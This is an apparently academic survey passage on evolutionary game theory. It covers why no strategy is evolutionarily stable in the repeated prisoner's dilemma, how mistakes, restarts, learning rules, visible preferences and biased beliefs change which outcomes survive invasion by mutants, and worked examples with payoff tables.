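Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that a mutant that ties with an existing strategy can outcompete it when a third strategy is also present. This is a stronger reason to call the existing strategy unstable than the tie alone, which may seem a harsh standard.

Brembs explains the argument with tit-for-tat as the incumbent. Its twin, tit-for-two-tats, defects only after two defections in a row. The two cooperate throughout when they meet, so they earn the same. The third strategy, suspicious tit-for-tat, defects in the first period and then copies its opponent. Recurrent mutation keeps a few players with this strategy in the population.

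- When tit-for-tat meets suspicious tit-for-tat, each keeps copying the other's last move, and they take turns defecting. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat averages about 0.18 in the running example.
- When tit-for-two-tats meets it, the opening defection goes unpunished, and both cooperate from the second period on. Tit-for-two-tats averages 0.8.

With suspicious players at 1% of the population, tit-for-two-tats earns about 0.006 more per period than tit-for-tat and spreads without drift. But it is no safer from invasion, because a player who defects every second period never triggers its punishment and averages 1.26 per period against it.

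The same construction works against any pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. When two copies of such a strategy play each other, play follows a single path, and their responses to all other histories go unused. A twin can differ from the incumbent in one of those responses. A third strategy can then steer play to that history and reward the twin's response over the incumbent's. Brembs reports that Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof covers all δ above the smaller of (T−R)/(T−P) and (P−S)/(R−S), where T, R, P and S are the payoffs of a lone defector, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a lone cooperator. In the running example this bound is 1/3, which is also the lowest δ at which grim trigger sustains cooperation.

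Randomising does not make a strategy evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Ware's *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989) ruled out stability for finite mixtures of pure strategies, and in 1994 Lorberbaum extended the result to strategies that randomise.

### A way out of every equilibrium

Neutral stability is easier to achieve, and infinitely many strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have it. But *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) shows that when the game is likely enough to continue, a population at any equilibrium is open to indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant drifts in and creates an advantage for a second mutant that could not have invaded alone. For example, unconditional cooperators can drift into a grim-trigger population, and defectors can then invade.

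Mutants can also lead a population out of defection. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, start with a population that always defects. Suspicious tit-for-tat can drift in, since it defects against defectors and against itself. A second mutant cooperates in the first two periods and then copies its opponent. Against a defector it loses 1 in each of the first two periods, an average of −0.19 at δ = 0.9. Against suspicious tit-for-tat it averages 0.8, because its opening cooperation leads its partner to cooperate from the second period on. In the running example, it can therefore invade once suspicious players exceed about 19% of the population. Replicator dynamics then eliminate the defectors and settle at about 94% of the new strategy and 6% suspicious tit-for-tat, with an average payoff of 0.99.

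García and van Veelen conclude that no equilibrium is fundamentally more stable than any other, so defection is no more permanent than cooperation. They also conclude that this would hold even if the players were cleverer, because the result allows every possible strategy.

One response is to compare how robust strategies are instead of requiring stability against every mutant. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) accept that part of Axelrod's evolutionary story is false, but find that retaliatory, conditionally cooperative strategies support the most robust equilibrium, the easiest to reach and to keep. The figures for δ = 0.9 illustrate this, since grim trigger needs 10.5% of the population to displace defectors, while defectors need 89.5% to displace it. But a comparison of two strategies leaves out unconditional cooperators, which make grim trigger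 vulnerable.

### Mistakes that break the ties

All these invasions start with a mutant that earns the same as the incumbents, because it differs from them only in situations that never arise. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation arises occasionally, and the mutant may earn less than the incumbents.

Suppose each player in the running example accidentally does the opposite of what they intend 1% of the time, and everyone sees the actual actions. Two grim players cooperate until the first mistake and defect from then on. At δ = 0.9, each averages about 0.84. A mutant who always cooperates earns just as much until the first mistake, but then keeps cooperating with a partner who defects, and averages about 0.69. Because the mutant now earns clearly less than the grim players instead of the same, unconditional cooperators no longer enter the population by drift.

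Boyd generalized this argument in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). When mistakes are always possible, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the only best response to itself after every possible sequence of behaviour. This condition resembles subgame perfection, except that no other response may do equally well.

Ordinary tit-for-tat fails the test, because at δ = 0.9 a player does better to overlook a partner's mistaken defection than to retaliate. Boyd showed that a modified tit-for-tat passes, but that always defecting passes too. A later paper, *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, likewise suggests that the negative results may be a technicality that depends on players being too perfect.

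Mistakes therefore bring back evolutionary stability without settling whether cooperation or defection will be stable.

### Why rare mistakes favour efficient play

Fudenberg and Maskin reached a more optimistic conclusion in 1990 by studying very patient players who make very rare mistakes. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, explains this result with a strategy called ALT. Two ALT players alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. If either breaks the pattern, both defect forever.

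In the running example, ALT earns a long-run average payoff of 0.5, half of what steady cooperation gives. If players make no mistakes, no mutant can invade, because a mutant that breaks the pattern triggers permanent defection and one that follows it earns the same as everyone else.

Mistakes sometimes break the pattern, and two ALT players then earn 0 forever. A mutant could play like ALT until that happens, then cooperate for one period as a signal. If its partner also cooperated in that period, the mutant would cooperate from then on, and otherwise it would defect forever.

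- Against ALT, the signal fails. The mutant loses 1 once, which disappears in a long-run average, so it earns 0, as ALT does.
- Against another mutant, the signal works. Both average almost 1 from then on, while an ALT player would have got 0.

The mutant never does worse than ALT over the long run and does better when it meets its own kind, so it spreads.

With discounting, signaling lowers the mutant's payoff. After the pattern breaks, ALT always defects, and the mutant earns what grim trigger earned in the first table. To invade, the mutants need more than 10.5% of the population at δ = 0.9 and about 1% at δ = 0.99. This reconciles Fudenberg and Maskin's result with Boyd's. At any fixed δ below 1, always defecting resists a small enough group of mutants, but a group of any given size can invade when players are patient enough.

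Bernergård (2010), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, sets out Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for strategies in general. Players care about long-run averages. They first compare two strategies assuming no mistakes occur, then, if the two tie, assuming one mistake, then two, and so on. Strategies must be finitely complex, meaning that a computer with a finite number of internal states could play them. This guarantees that for each strategy there is some history after which its players do worst. A mutant can safely signal after that history, because the incumbents can't punish it with a lower payoff. If the worst payoff is not part of an efficient pair, one that gives the two players the highest possible total, the mutant can gain by signalling and then playing efficiently with other mutants.

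The prisoner's dilemma has only one efficient payoff pair, 1 each, so a stable strategy must return to full cooperation even after its worst history. This rules out permanent punishment, including grim trigger's. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a strategy that survives. It cooperates in the first period and whenever both players did the same thing in the previous period, and otherwise defects. After one mistaken defection, both players defect once and then both cooperate again. In the running example, a deliberate defector gains 0.5 in one period and loses 1 in the next, so the strategy deters a single defection for any δ of at least 0.5.

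Because the punishment is brief, the strategy deters defection only when the temptation to defect is small enough. Against an opponent who always defects, it cooperates every second period, so the opponent's long-run average payoff is (1+g)/2. This is less than the cooperators' payoff of 1 only if g is below 1. Axelrod's tournament payoffs correspond to g = 1, so a constant defector earns exactly as much as the cooperators.

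In other games, evolutionary stability may guarantee much less. Maskin considers a battle of the sexes in which coordinating on one activity gives the players payoffs of 1 and 2, and coordinating on the other gives them 2 and 1. Taking turns would give each player an average of 1.5, but the theorem guarantees only an average close to 1, the lower payoff in an efficient outcome.

Maskin also describes a game in which a stable strategy is inefficient. The players earn 2 each along the agreed path, although other outcomes pay 4 to one and 1 to the other, a higher total. If either player deviates, they switch permanently to the outcome that gives the deviator 1 and the other player 4. The agreed path survives because this punishment is already efficient, so a mutant cannot move the players to a better outcome once it begins. This resembles the logic of renegotiation, except that mutants take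 the place of players who talk.

### Punishers who are too indifferent

The belief-free equilibria of games with private signals are vulnerable to invasion by mutants. They make every player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so a mutant that always defects does as well against the incumbents as they do against each other.

In the earlier example, with δ = 0.9 and signals wrong one time in ten, incumbents and mutants both earn 0.9375 against an incumbent that starts by cooperating. Against mutants, which always defect, an incumbent averages −0.625 because it defects with probability only 0.085 after a bad signal and sometimes returns to cooperation after a false good one. Two mutants who meet earn 0. Mutants therefore earn more than incumbents at every population share, so they can invade without first reaching a minimum number.

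Heller proved that this weakness is general. No belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless it repeats one-shot equilibria, and for almost all payoffs none of the others is even neutrally stable, provided that signals carry some information. The proof of the stronger result uses mutants that treat their past actions and signals as a shared source of randomness. Because these records are correlated, two mutants can coordinate their later actions in a way that two incumbents do not.

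Neutral stability may be too strong a requirement, as some reasonable equilibria of simple games lack it. Heller therefore introduced a very weak requirement, which an equilibrium fails only if a chain of mutants, each earning more than its predecessor in every mixture of the two, leads from the equilibrium to an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation fails even this requirement. A strategy that defects whenever defecting is among the best responses can displace the equilibrium, and permanent defection can then displace that strategy. The equilibria that Bhaskar and Obara constructed also fail, although players in them have a strict preference after most signals.

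Stable cooperation is possible when the players' errors are strongly enough correlated, or when players can report their signals to each other. Independent errors look even worse for cooperation after a 2013 result by Sugaya and Takahashi, who found that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in what players observe. Together with Heller's result, this suggests that permanent defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that withstands small changes in both the signals and the opponents' behaviour. Heller left open whether a new kind of strategy could make cooperation stable with independent signals.

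### Cycles in simulated populations

If mutations can lead a population away from every equilibrium, its strategies should keep changing. Early simulations were often too short to show this. Axelrod evolved a population of 20 strategies, each based on the previous three periods, for 50 to 150 generations. Reciprocal strategies resembling tit-for-tat dominated, though cooperation sometimes collapsed and recovered. In David Fogel's 1993 simulations, populations of 100 evolved from defection to cooperation, but most runs lasted only 200 generations and none lasted more than 1,000. Kristian Lindgren's simulations, in which players made mistakes, ran for up to 90,000 generations and produced clear cycles.

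García and van Veelen designed their simulations to match the theory. Each of 512 individuals has a strategy represented by a machine with any number of internal states. Each state determines the current action and the next state for each action the opponent might take. An individual mutates with probability 1 in 10,000. A mutation adds or deletes a state, changes a state's action or redirects a transition, so a sequence of mutations can lead from any strategy to any other. Each generation, the individuals meet in random pairs, and the next generation inherits strategies in proportion to their payoffs. The game continues with probability 0.75 after each round, and the payoffs are equivalent to g = l = 0.5.

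Cooperation is risk dominant at these values because the threshold is 0.5, yet the populations alternated between cooperation and defection. Larger populations changed more smoothly because random effects average out. García and van Veelen argue that the long-run level of cooperation depends less on how sophisticated the strategies are than on which mutations tend to appear.

Three strategies are enough to produce this cycle. In 2005, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found it in finite populations that contained only always defect, tit-for-tat and always cooperate. Reciprocators replace defectors, unconditional cooperators drift in among the reciprocators, and defectors return.

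Noise changes which strategies succeed. In simulations that Brembs describes, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund started with 100 strategies that responded to the opponent's last move with fixed probabilities. Strategies close to always defect did best at first, but they ran out of victims, and tit-for-tat replaced them. A generous version of tit-for-tat that overlooks some defections then took over. Generosity has a limit, because a permanent defector who meets cooperation with probability z earns (1+g)z on average. In the running example, the generous player can overlook at most two thirds of defections. With Axelrod's payoffs, the best share to overlook is one third, because overlooking more would also reward occasional defections.

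When Nowak and Sigmund let strategies respond to both players' last moves, more than 80% of 40 simulations ended with a strategy close to Fudenberg and Maskin's, which cooperates after both players made the same move. Nowak and Sigmund named it Pavlov. Because g = 1 in these simulations, exact Pavlov does badly against permanent defectors, but a version that cooperates after mutual defection with probability 0.995 instead of 1 resists them. In another model with 16 strategies and a small chance of errors, the population never settled and sometimes moved chaotically. When errors were more likely, the oscillations stopped and defecting strategies prevailed.

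### Partners who can start again

In all these models a defector has to stay with the partner it has cheated. If it can leave, it may escape punishment. Brembs reports a model by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar in which defectors abandon a partner who stops cooperating and look for another. Cooperation is stable only if the search takes long enough. With the running example's payoffs, cooperation is unstable if finding a new victim takes one period or less, however long cooperators stay together.

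*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies a population in which the only punishment is starting over. Each player follows a fixed sequence of actions, then repeats the last one forever. As soon as two partners' actions differ, both restart their sequences.

A player who cooperates from the start is helpless here, since a defector gets 1.5 from them in every period. Cooperation can be stable only if partners first go through what Russell and colleagues call a hazing period, in which both defect. A cheat then has to sit through the hazing again. With k periods of hazing, a player who cheats later gains g and loses the next k periods of cooperation, so cheating does not pay if

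g ≤ δ + δ² + … + δ^k.

In the running example, one period of hazing requires δ of at least 0.5, and two periods require about 0.37. As the number of periods k grows, the condition approaches the one for grim trigger, g ≤ δ/(1−δ), which requires δ of at least 1/3.

Russell and colleagues also bounded the share of possible starting populations that end up in permanent defection under replicator dynamics. At δ = 0.9 in the running example, the share is at most 71% when the sequences have two steps, 45% when they have three, and 10.5% when they can be very long. This last bound equals the share that grim trigger needed to displace defectors, and it falls to zero as δ approaches 1.

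In simulations with seven-step sequences and 100,000 random starting points, populations most often settled on sequences with longer hazing than the best cooperative sequence, which has the shortest hazing that works. Each of the many other stable sequences exploits the best one by defecting at some step where it cooperates. A more efficient mutant also has no safe way to signal to these incumbents, although it had one against ALT. If it cooperates while the incumbent is still defecting, the mismatch sends both back to the start, where the same thing happens again.

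If relationships also restart by accident with probability e per period, the effect is the same as lowering δ to δ(1−e). In the running example, no cooperative sequence is stable when e is 2/3 or more. Even a small e keeps the bound on defection above zero no matter how patient the players are, and the bound is about 5% for e = 0.05.

### Longer games that protect unfair play

Patience can also help exploiters. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, study how two players divide one unit of money or food. In each period, an offerer offers either 0.5 or 0.05, and an accepter simultaneously demands at least 0.5 or at least 0.05. If the offer is below the demand, both get nothing. Otherwise the accepter receives the offer and the offerer keeps the rest. Offerers and accepters form separate populations.

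Mandal and colleagues allow only strategies that respond to the partner's last move. A fair player always chooses the high amount, and an unfair player always chooses the low one. A complier starts high and then copies the partner. Two compliers share equally in every period, so each averages 0.5.

An unfair offerer who meets a complying accepter gets nothing in the first period. The accepter then copies the low offer by lowering the demand, and the offerer keeps 0.95 in every later period, an average of 0.95δ. Being unfair does better than the fair payoff of 0.5 if δ is above 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The unfair offerer averages 0.285 at δ = 0.3 and 0.855 at δ = 0.9. The offerer loses 0.5 once and then gains 0.45 per period, the reverse of the usual order, so a longer relationship makes unfairness more attractive.

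Fair accepters, who never lower their demand, do better against unfair offerers. At every δ, a population of complying offerers and fair accepters resists mutants who are unfair in both roles. But complying accepters earn just as much as fair ones when all offers are high, so their share can grow by drift, like that of unconditional cooperators among grim players. At δ = 0.9, unfair offerers can invade once compliers exceed about 58% of accepters. Fair accepters then earn less than compliers, because a fair accepter gets nothing from an unfair offerer, while a complier gets 0.05 per period from the second period on.

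Mandal and colleagues followed finite populations of 50 offerers and 50 accepters for 100,000 generations, starting from complete unfairness. Fair outcomes were more common at δ = 0.3 than at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.9, pairs of compliers had almost disappeared, and unfair offerers with complying accepters had become common. The comparison depends on the short list of strategies, because an accepter can punish only by refusing a deal and cannot punish a past low offer later. With richer strategies, the folk theorem implies that patient players could also sustain equal division, but not that they would choose it.

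### Mutations in how players learn

Selection can act on how players revise their strategies as well as on the strategies themselves. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players who repeatedly try small random changes to their strategies. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises their own payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1, most of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual defection, and about 6% ended in mutual cooperation.

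Under the alternative rule, the learner keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are similar, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. Most pairs ended up cooperating even if only one player learned this way. Starting from mutual defection, this learner begins to cooperate some of the time, although this lowers its own payoff, and then learns to cooperate conditionally. Once its strategy makes cooperation the best response, the selfish partner learns to cooperate too.

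McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. When rules changed about as fast as strategies, selection favoured selfish learning, because the other rule's early sacrifice had a large effect on its payoff. When rules changed more slowly, payoffs reflected the eventual outcome of learning, and the other rule repeatedly invaded populations of selfish learners.

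## Invasion by mutants with visible preferences or biased beliefs

The mutants in the previous section looked like everyone else, so incumbents could respond only after a mutant had defected. Sometimes incumbents can recognize a mutant before play begins, for example from a known bad temper or an openly held ideology. They can then refuse to cooperate from the first encounter.

### Recognition in place of repetition

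Suppose players in the running example meet only once. Mutants always defect. Incumbents recognise a mutant with probability r and defect against any they recognise, but otherwise cooperate. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the literature.

A mutant earns 1+g from an incumbent who fails to recognise it and 0 from one who does. While mutants are rare, incumbents earn about 1, so mutants gain nothing when

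(1−r)(1+g) ≤ 1, which is the same as r ≥ g/(1+g).

With g = 0.5 the threshold is 1/3, which is also the lowest δ at which grim trigger deters defection. The two thresholds are equal because 1−r, the share of encounters in which the mutant gets no response, replaces 1−δ, the weight on the one period before grim trigger's punishment starts.

If play repeats and the first defection reveals the mutant, the mutant earns 1+g only if nobody recognised it, and only once. The condition becomes

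(1−r)(1−δ)(1+g) ≤ 1.

| Recognition probability r | Lowest δ that deters the mutant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 or more | 0 |

Incumbents may also mistake each other for mutants. If each does so independently with probability 0.1, incumbents average 0.855 in a single encounter instead of 1, and r must then be at least 0.43 to deter a defecting mutant.

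### Tastes that change how others behave

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, in which individuals inherit or copy preferences instead of strategies. Individuals act on their preferences, but how widely those preferences spread depends on material payoffs. The approach can explain why a taste for acts that lower one's own material payoff, such as retaliation, might spread.

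In a variant of the division game from the previous section, an offerer proposes to give a responder either 0.5 or 0.05 of one unit, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts 0.05, so offerers propose 0.05. A responder who resents unfair offers would refuse 0.05, so an offerer who can see the resentment proposes 0.5, and the resentful responder earns ten times as much without ever refusing an offer.

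If offerers recognise a rare resentful responder with probability r and otherwise make the low offer, this responder averages 0.5r, which exceeds 0.05 when r is above 0.1. If offerers cannot see the resentment, the responder refuses every offer, earns nothing and leaves no successors. Friedman and Singh (2009) study how a taste for vengeance can survive in large, unstructured groups where opponents observe it imperfectly.

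Preferences can also sustain cooperation in games with a known end, where ordinary threats unravel. Joel Guttman's 2003 article on the evolution of preferences for reciprocity concerns finitely repeated play. The running example shows how recognition could help there. Suppose incumbents like to cooperate with anyone who has cooperated so far, even in the last period. Over T periods without discounting, two incumbents earn T each. A self-interested mutant that they fail to recognise does best to cooperate until the last period and then defect, for a total of T+g. If they recognise it, it earns 0. The mutant therefore gains nothing when

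r ≥ g/(T+g).

The threshold for r is 1/3 for one period, 0.2 for two and about 0.05 for ten. A longer relationship requires much less recognition, but always some, because at r = 0 the mutant ends up ahead by g however long the game lasts.

### Mutants that recognise each other

Recognition can help mutants too. In 1990 Arthur Robson described mutants with a "secret handshake", a signal that only they notice. In a population that always defects, these mutants defect against incumbents and earn 0, as the incumbents do, but they cooperate with each other and earn 1. Because the handshake identifies partners without any loss of payoff, the mutants do better than the incumbents at any population share. The mutant that invaded ALT in the previous section had to risk a loss of 1 to find out who its partner was, so with discounting it needed a minimum share of the population.

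Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) considers every possible preference over outcomes. Each player sees the opponent's preferences with some probability, which plays the role of r, and otherwise learns nothing about them.

- If players always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would pay more if everyone used it. Otherwise, a mutant can behave like the incumbents when it meets them and play the efficient strategy with its own kind. The incumbents notice the mutant, but they care only about outcomes, and their usual behaviour is still a best reply to it.
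- If players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Otherwise, a self-interested mutant can play its best reply to the incumbents without provoking any response. Every strict equilibrium, in which a player who switches alone earns strictly less, is stable.

In the running example, full visibility therefore favours cooperation and no visibility favours defection. When r is close to 1, any stable outcome in which nobody randomises must still be efficient. But a strict equilibrium that is stable at r = 0 may become unstable as soon as r is positive.

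*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable at any positive r. A similar effect appears in the running example. Suppose rare mutants defect unless they recognise another mutant. When two of them meet, both recognise each other with probability r² and earn 1 each. With probability 2r(1−r) only one recognises the other, and that one earns −1 while the other earns 1.5, an average of 0.25. Mutants therefore average 0.5r(1+r) against each other, which is 0.055 at r = 0.1. The incumbents earn 0, so the mutants spread. With l = 3 instead of 1, a mutant who cooperates alone loses more, and mutants gain only if r is above 0.6.

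Tu and Juang's model has separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. With two populations, a strict equilibrium is stable at every r if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. With three or more, such an equilibrium may not be stable at every r, because mutants from different populations can offset their losses in some matches with gains in others.

*A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that the instability at small r depends on the kind of signal. In Dekel and colleagues' model, players rarely receive a signal when r is small, but any signal they receive is correct. Pardo finds that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, however often the signal arrives. When mutants are rare, a weak signal leaves a player nearly certain that the opponent is an incumbent, so cooperating in response would lose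 1 almost every time.

### Incumbents that treat other types differently

Incumbents in Dekel and colleagues' model see the mutants, but their preferences don't depend on the opponent's type. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, keep the model but allow this dependence. Their main example is a type that wants to play a certain way with its own kind and to minimise everyone else's material payoff.

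Mutants that recognise each other have no advantage against this type, because incumbents recognise them too and respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, the incumbents need only know that an opponent is not one of them, because defection is the right punishment for every kind of mutant.

Herold and Kuzmics prove that any symmetric outcome that pays more than the minmax payoff is stable if r is close enough to 1. This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but the players meet only once. A stable outcome can be inefficient, even wasting most of what the incumbents could earn. In the running example, suppose each incumbent defects against mutants it recognises and otherwise cooperates with a fixed probability. The recognition needed to keep out a mutant that always defects is as follows.

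| How often incumbents cooperate with each other | Incumbents' average payoff | Lowest r |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.33 |
| Half the time | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| One time in ten | 0.055 | 0.63 |

This stability is stricter than any possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, because incumbents earn strictly more than every possible mutant. Unconditional cooperators can't drift in here as they did among grim players. Incumbents who recognise an unconditional cooperator defect against it, even though it always cooperates, so it earns (1−r) − rl on average, which is 0 at r = 0.5.

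Populations that do not discriminate are open to the indirect invasions described earlier. Suppose everyone likes mutual cooperation and so cooperates with everyone. A mutant that behaves identically, but would prefer to cooperate with some type not yet present even if that type defected, can drift in until it has replaced the original population. When that type appears, it defects against the mutants, who still cooperate, and earns 1.5. Herold and Kuzmics show that this can happen in any game where one player can earn more than the efficient symmetric payoff.

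Herold and Kuzmics also cite evidence that people care about an opponent's motives as well as the outcome. In an experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine, workers responded differently to the same wage depending on whether the employer had chosen a low wage that luck raised or a high wage that luck lowered. Herold and Kuzmics acknowledge that subjects in a one-shot experiment may instead be mistakenly acting as if the game will be repeated.

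### False beliefs that pay

People may also differ in what they believe. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020), each player has a bias, a rule that turns the opponent's actual behaviour into the behaviour the player perceives. Players choose a best reply to what they perceive, but their success depends on what the opponent actually does. In a biased-belief equilibrium, no player could do better with a different bias, given that the opponent would notice and adjust.

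Heller and Winter interpret this as the result of social learning in two large populations. Incumbents can tell when they meet someone with an unusual bias, and both sides gradually adjust until each chooses a best reply to what they perceive. Newcomers then copy the biases of the more successful members of their own population.

The example with two competing firms is the quantity game used earlier, on a different scale. Its one-shot equilibrium, in which each firm produces 2/3 and earns 4/9, is not stable if both firms perceive each other accurately. A mutant firm that wrongly believes its rival will produce nothing produces 1. The rival sees this and cuts its output to 1/2, so the mutant earns 1/2, more than the 4/9 it would earn with accurate beliefs.

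If each firm instead believes that its rival will produce 2/3 whatever the rival actually does, the one-shot equilibrium is stable, because a mutant can't make such a firm cut its output. Heller and Winter show that fixed beliefs of this kind can support any Nash equilibrium.

An unequal outcome is also stable. One firm always believes its rival will produce nothing, and the other perceives accurately. The first firm earns 1/2 and the second earns 1/4, and neither would gain from a different bias. In the repeated game, the threat of returning to the one-shot equilibrium could not enforce these payoffs.

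If the rival notices a changed bias only with probability r, the stubborn firm's best false belief is more moderate. Heller and Winter's formulas give these values.

| r | Stubborn firm's belief about rival's output | Rival's actual output | Stubborn firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

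When nobody can notice a bias, having one doesn't help, and the belief that pays best is the true one.

### Punishing a mutant for its bias

After a mutant appears, its game with the incumbents may have several equilibria. Heller and Winter's weakest definition requires only one equilibrium in which the mutant doesn't gain. Almost anything meets this requirement, as illustrated by the hawk-dove game described earlier, where two doves get 4 each, two hawks get 0 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 while the dove gets 1.

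Suppose every incumbent believes that opponents play hawk half the time, whatever they actually do. An incumbent then expects 2.5 from either hawk or dove, so it is willing to play either. Incumbents play dove with each other and earn 4 each. When they recognise an opponent with a different bias, they play hawk, which limits that opponent to 1. If incumbents couldn't recognise mutants, a mutant could play hawk against them and earn 5. If they recognise it with probability r, it averages 5(1−r), which is no more than the incumbents' 4 when r is at least 0.2, and that is enough to keep it out.

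In the general proof, too, each player has a fixed belief that makes all their reasonable actions look equally good, so they are willing both to follow the agreed behaviour and to punish. Heller and Winter's first folk theorem covers every game with two actions per player, and larger games in which a suitable belief exists. An outcome is an equilibrium in this weak sense if and only if nobody uses a strictly dominated strategy (one that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does) and each player gets at least the lowest payoff that an opponent can impose without using such a strategy.

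Incumbents in this construction punish a mutant for the bias itself, even though they believe it plays hawk half the time, like everyone else. Heller and Winter consider this implausible, because a player who sees no change in the opponent's behaviour, and whose usual action is still a best reply, has no reason to act differently.

Their second folk theorem requires the mutant to fail in every equilibrium that might follow. It covers games in which players choose a number, such as a price or quantity, and the payoff functions meet certain conditions on their shape. In the quantity game, firms can then share the monopoly profit, each producing 1/2 and earning 1/2. For 1/2 to be a best reply, each firm has to believe that its rival is producing 1. If the rival produces noticeably more than 1/2, the firm believes the rival is producing nothing and responds by producing 1, which leaves the rival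 with at most 1/4. The firm therefore has to mistake an increase in its rival's output for a fall. The proof constructs a bias of this kind for any suitable outcome.

Heller and Winter's main definition excludes both devices. Players may misjudge how much an opponent's behaviour has changed, but not the direction of the change. They also can't start punishing when they perceive no change and their usual action is still a best reply.

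This rules out collusion in the quantity game. If a firm produces less than its best reply to the rival's actual output, a mutant gains directly by producing slightly more. The rival perceives at least as much output as before, so it does not raise its own output, and the mutant is not hurt. In any equilibrium, each firm therefore produces at least its best reply, and joint profit is never higher than in the one-shot equilibrium. A similar argument rules out both players playing dove.

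Competition on price gives the opposite result. In another of Heller and Winter's examples, two shops at opposite ends of a street sell the same product and have no production costs. Customers are spread along the street and prefer the nearer shop. With one set of travel costs, the one-shot equilibrium price is 1 and each shop earns 1/2. Biased beliefs can sustain a price of 2, at which each earns 1. When its rival charges s, between 0.5 and 2, a shop believes the rival is charging 2s−1, and its best reply is to charge s. So if a mutant cuts its price within this range, its rival matches the cut.

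If the rival did not respond, the mutant could charge 1.5 and earn 1.125. The price of 2 survives if the rival recognises the mutant with probability at least 1/2. Price-matching deters undercutting here without any future periods.

Heller and Winter therefore predict that efficient outcomes are easier to support in games where one player's restraint makes the other want to show restraint too, as in price competition. They cite experiments by Jan Potters and Sigrid Suetens (2009), who found significantly more cooperation in such games than in games like the quantity game.

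### How the outcomes differ from those of repeated games

In both theories, players avoid a deviation because the opponent would respond to it, but patient players in a repeated game can support more outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best reply to any belief, so biased beliefs cannot make a player cooperate, but the prospect of later payoffs can. Herold and Kuzmics's types cooperate in a single encounter only because they enjoy cooperating with their own type.

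Firms with biased beliefs also can't punish as harshly as patient firms. In the quantity game, patient firms can drive a rival's profit to zero. But a firm with biased beliefs never produces more than 1, which is its best reply when the rival produces nothing, so it can't push the rival's profit below 1/4.

Adding a third action to a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation possible. In Heller and Winter's game, that action is withdrawal, which gives both players 0. If a player mistakes an opponent's cooperation for withdrawal, every action seems to give 0, so cooperating is as good as anything else. If the opponent defects with any positive probability, the player perceives that correctly and defects. Two players with this bias cooperate and get 10 each, while a mutant that defects gets at most 1 instead of the 11 it would get against a cooperator.

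Most of Heller and Winter's restrictions on possible outcomes hold at every recognition probability r, but their results on which outcomes biases can support, including both folk theorems, mostly require r to be close to 1. This is because, as in the single-encounter calculation above, a mutant's gain when nobody notices it is limited and it loses whenever an opponent does notice, so its losses outweigh its gains if r is high enough.

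### Why would types be visible?

If opponents cannot see preferences, material self-interest does best, at least when players from a large population are matched at random. According to Tu and Juang, Larry Samuelson criticised the indirect evolutionary approach in 2001 for considering only a few possible preferences and relying on perfect observability. Dekel and colleagues answered the first criticism by allowing all preferences over outcomes. They partly answered the second by allowing intermediate degrees of observability, but they still take the degree as given.

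Herold and Kuzmics doubt that players would answer truthfully if asked about their preferences, since the answers would affect how others treated them. They suggest instead that individuals with different preferences may differ in some way that they can't hide and that others can sense. Heller and Winter point to habits that create biases and also reveal them. Someone who reads only partisan news, follows an ideology passionately or has a narcissistic personality gives others some evidence of how they see the world.

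The assumption that players can see each other's biases is more plausible when they act through agents. A firm can publicly appoint a stubborn negotiator, whose bias is easier to verify than a private belief. Heller and Winter prove that their weakest equilibrium concept is equivalent to equilibrium in a game where each side first chooses a biased agent, and the agents then see each other's biases and play.

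Mutants may also fake a visible sign. In a population where handshake mutants cooperate with each other, a second mutant can give the handshake and then defect. It earns 1.5 from each cooperator it meets, while they earn only 1 from each other, so it displaces them. Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull studied players who send messages that don't affect their payoffs before a one-shot game. Herold and Kuzmics report that neutrally stable outcomes in that model can't give higher payoffs than the best one-shot equilibrium, so in the prisoner's dilemma only mutual defection can be neutrally stable.

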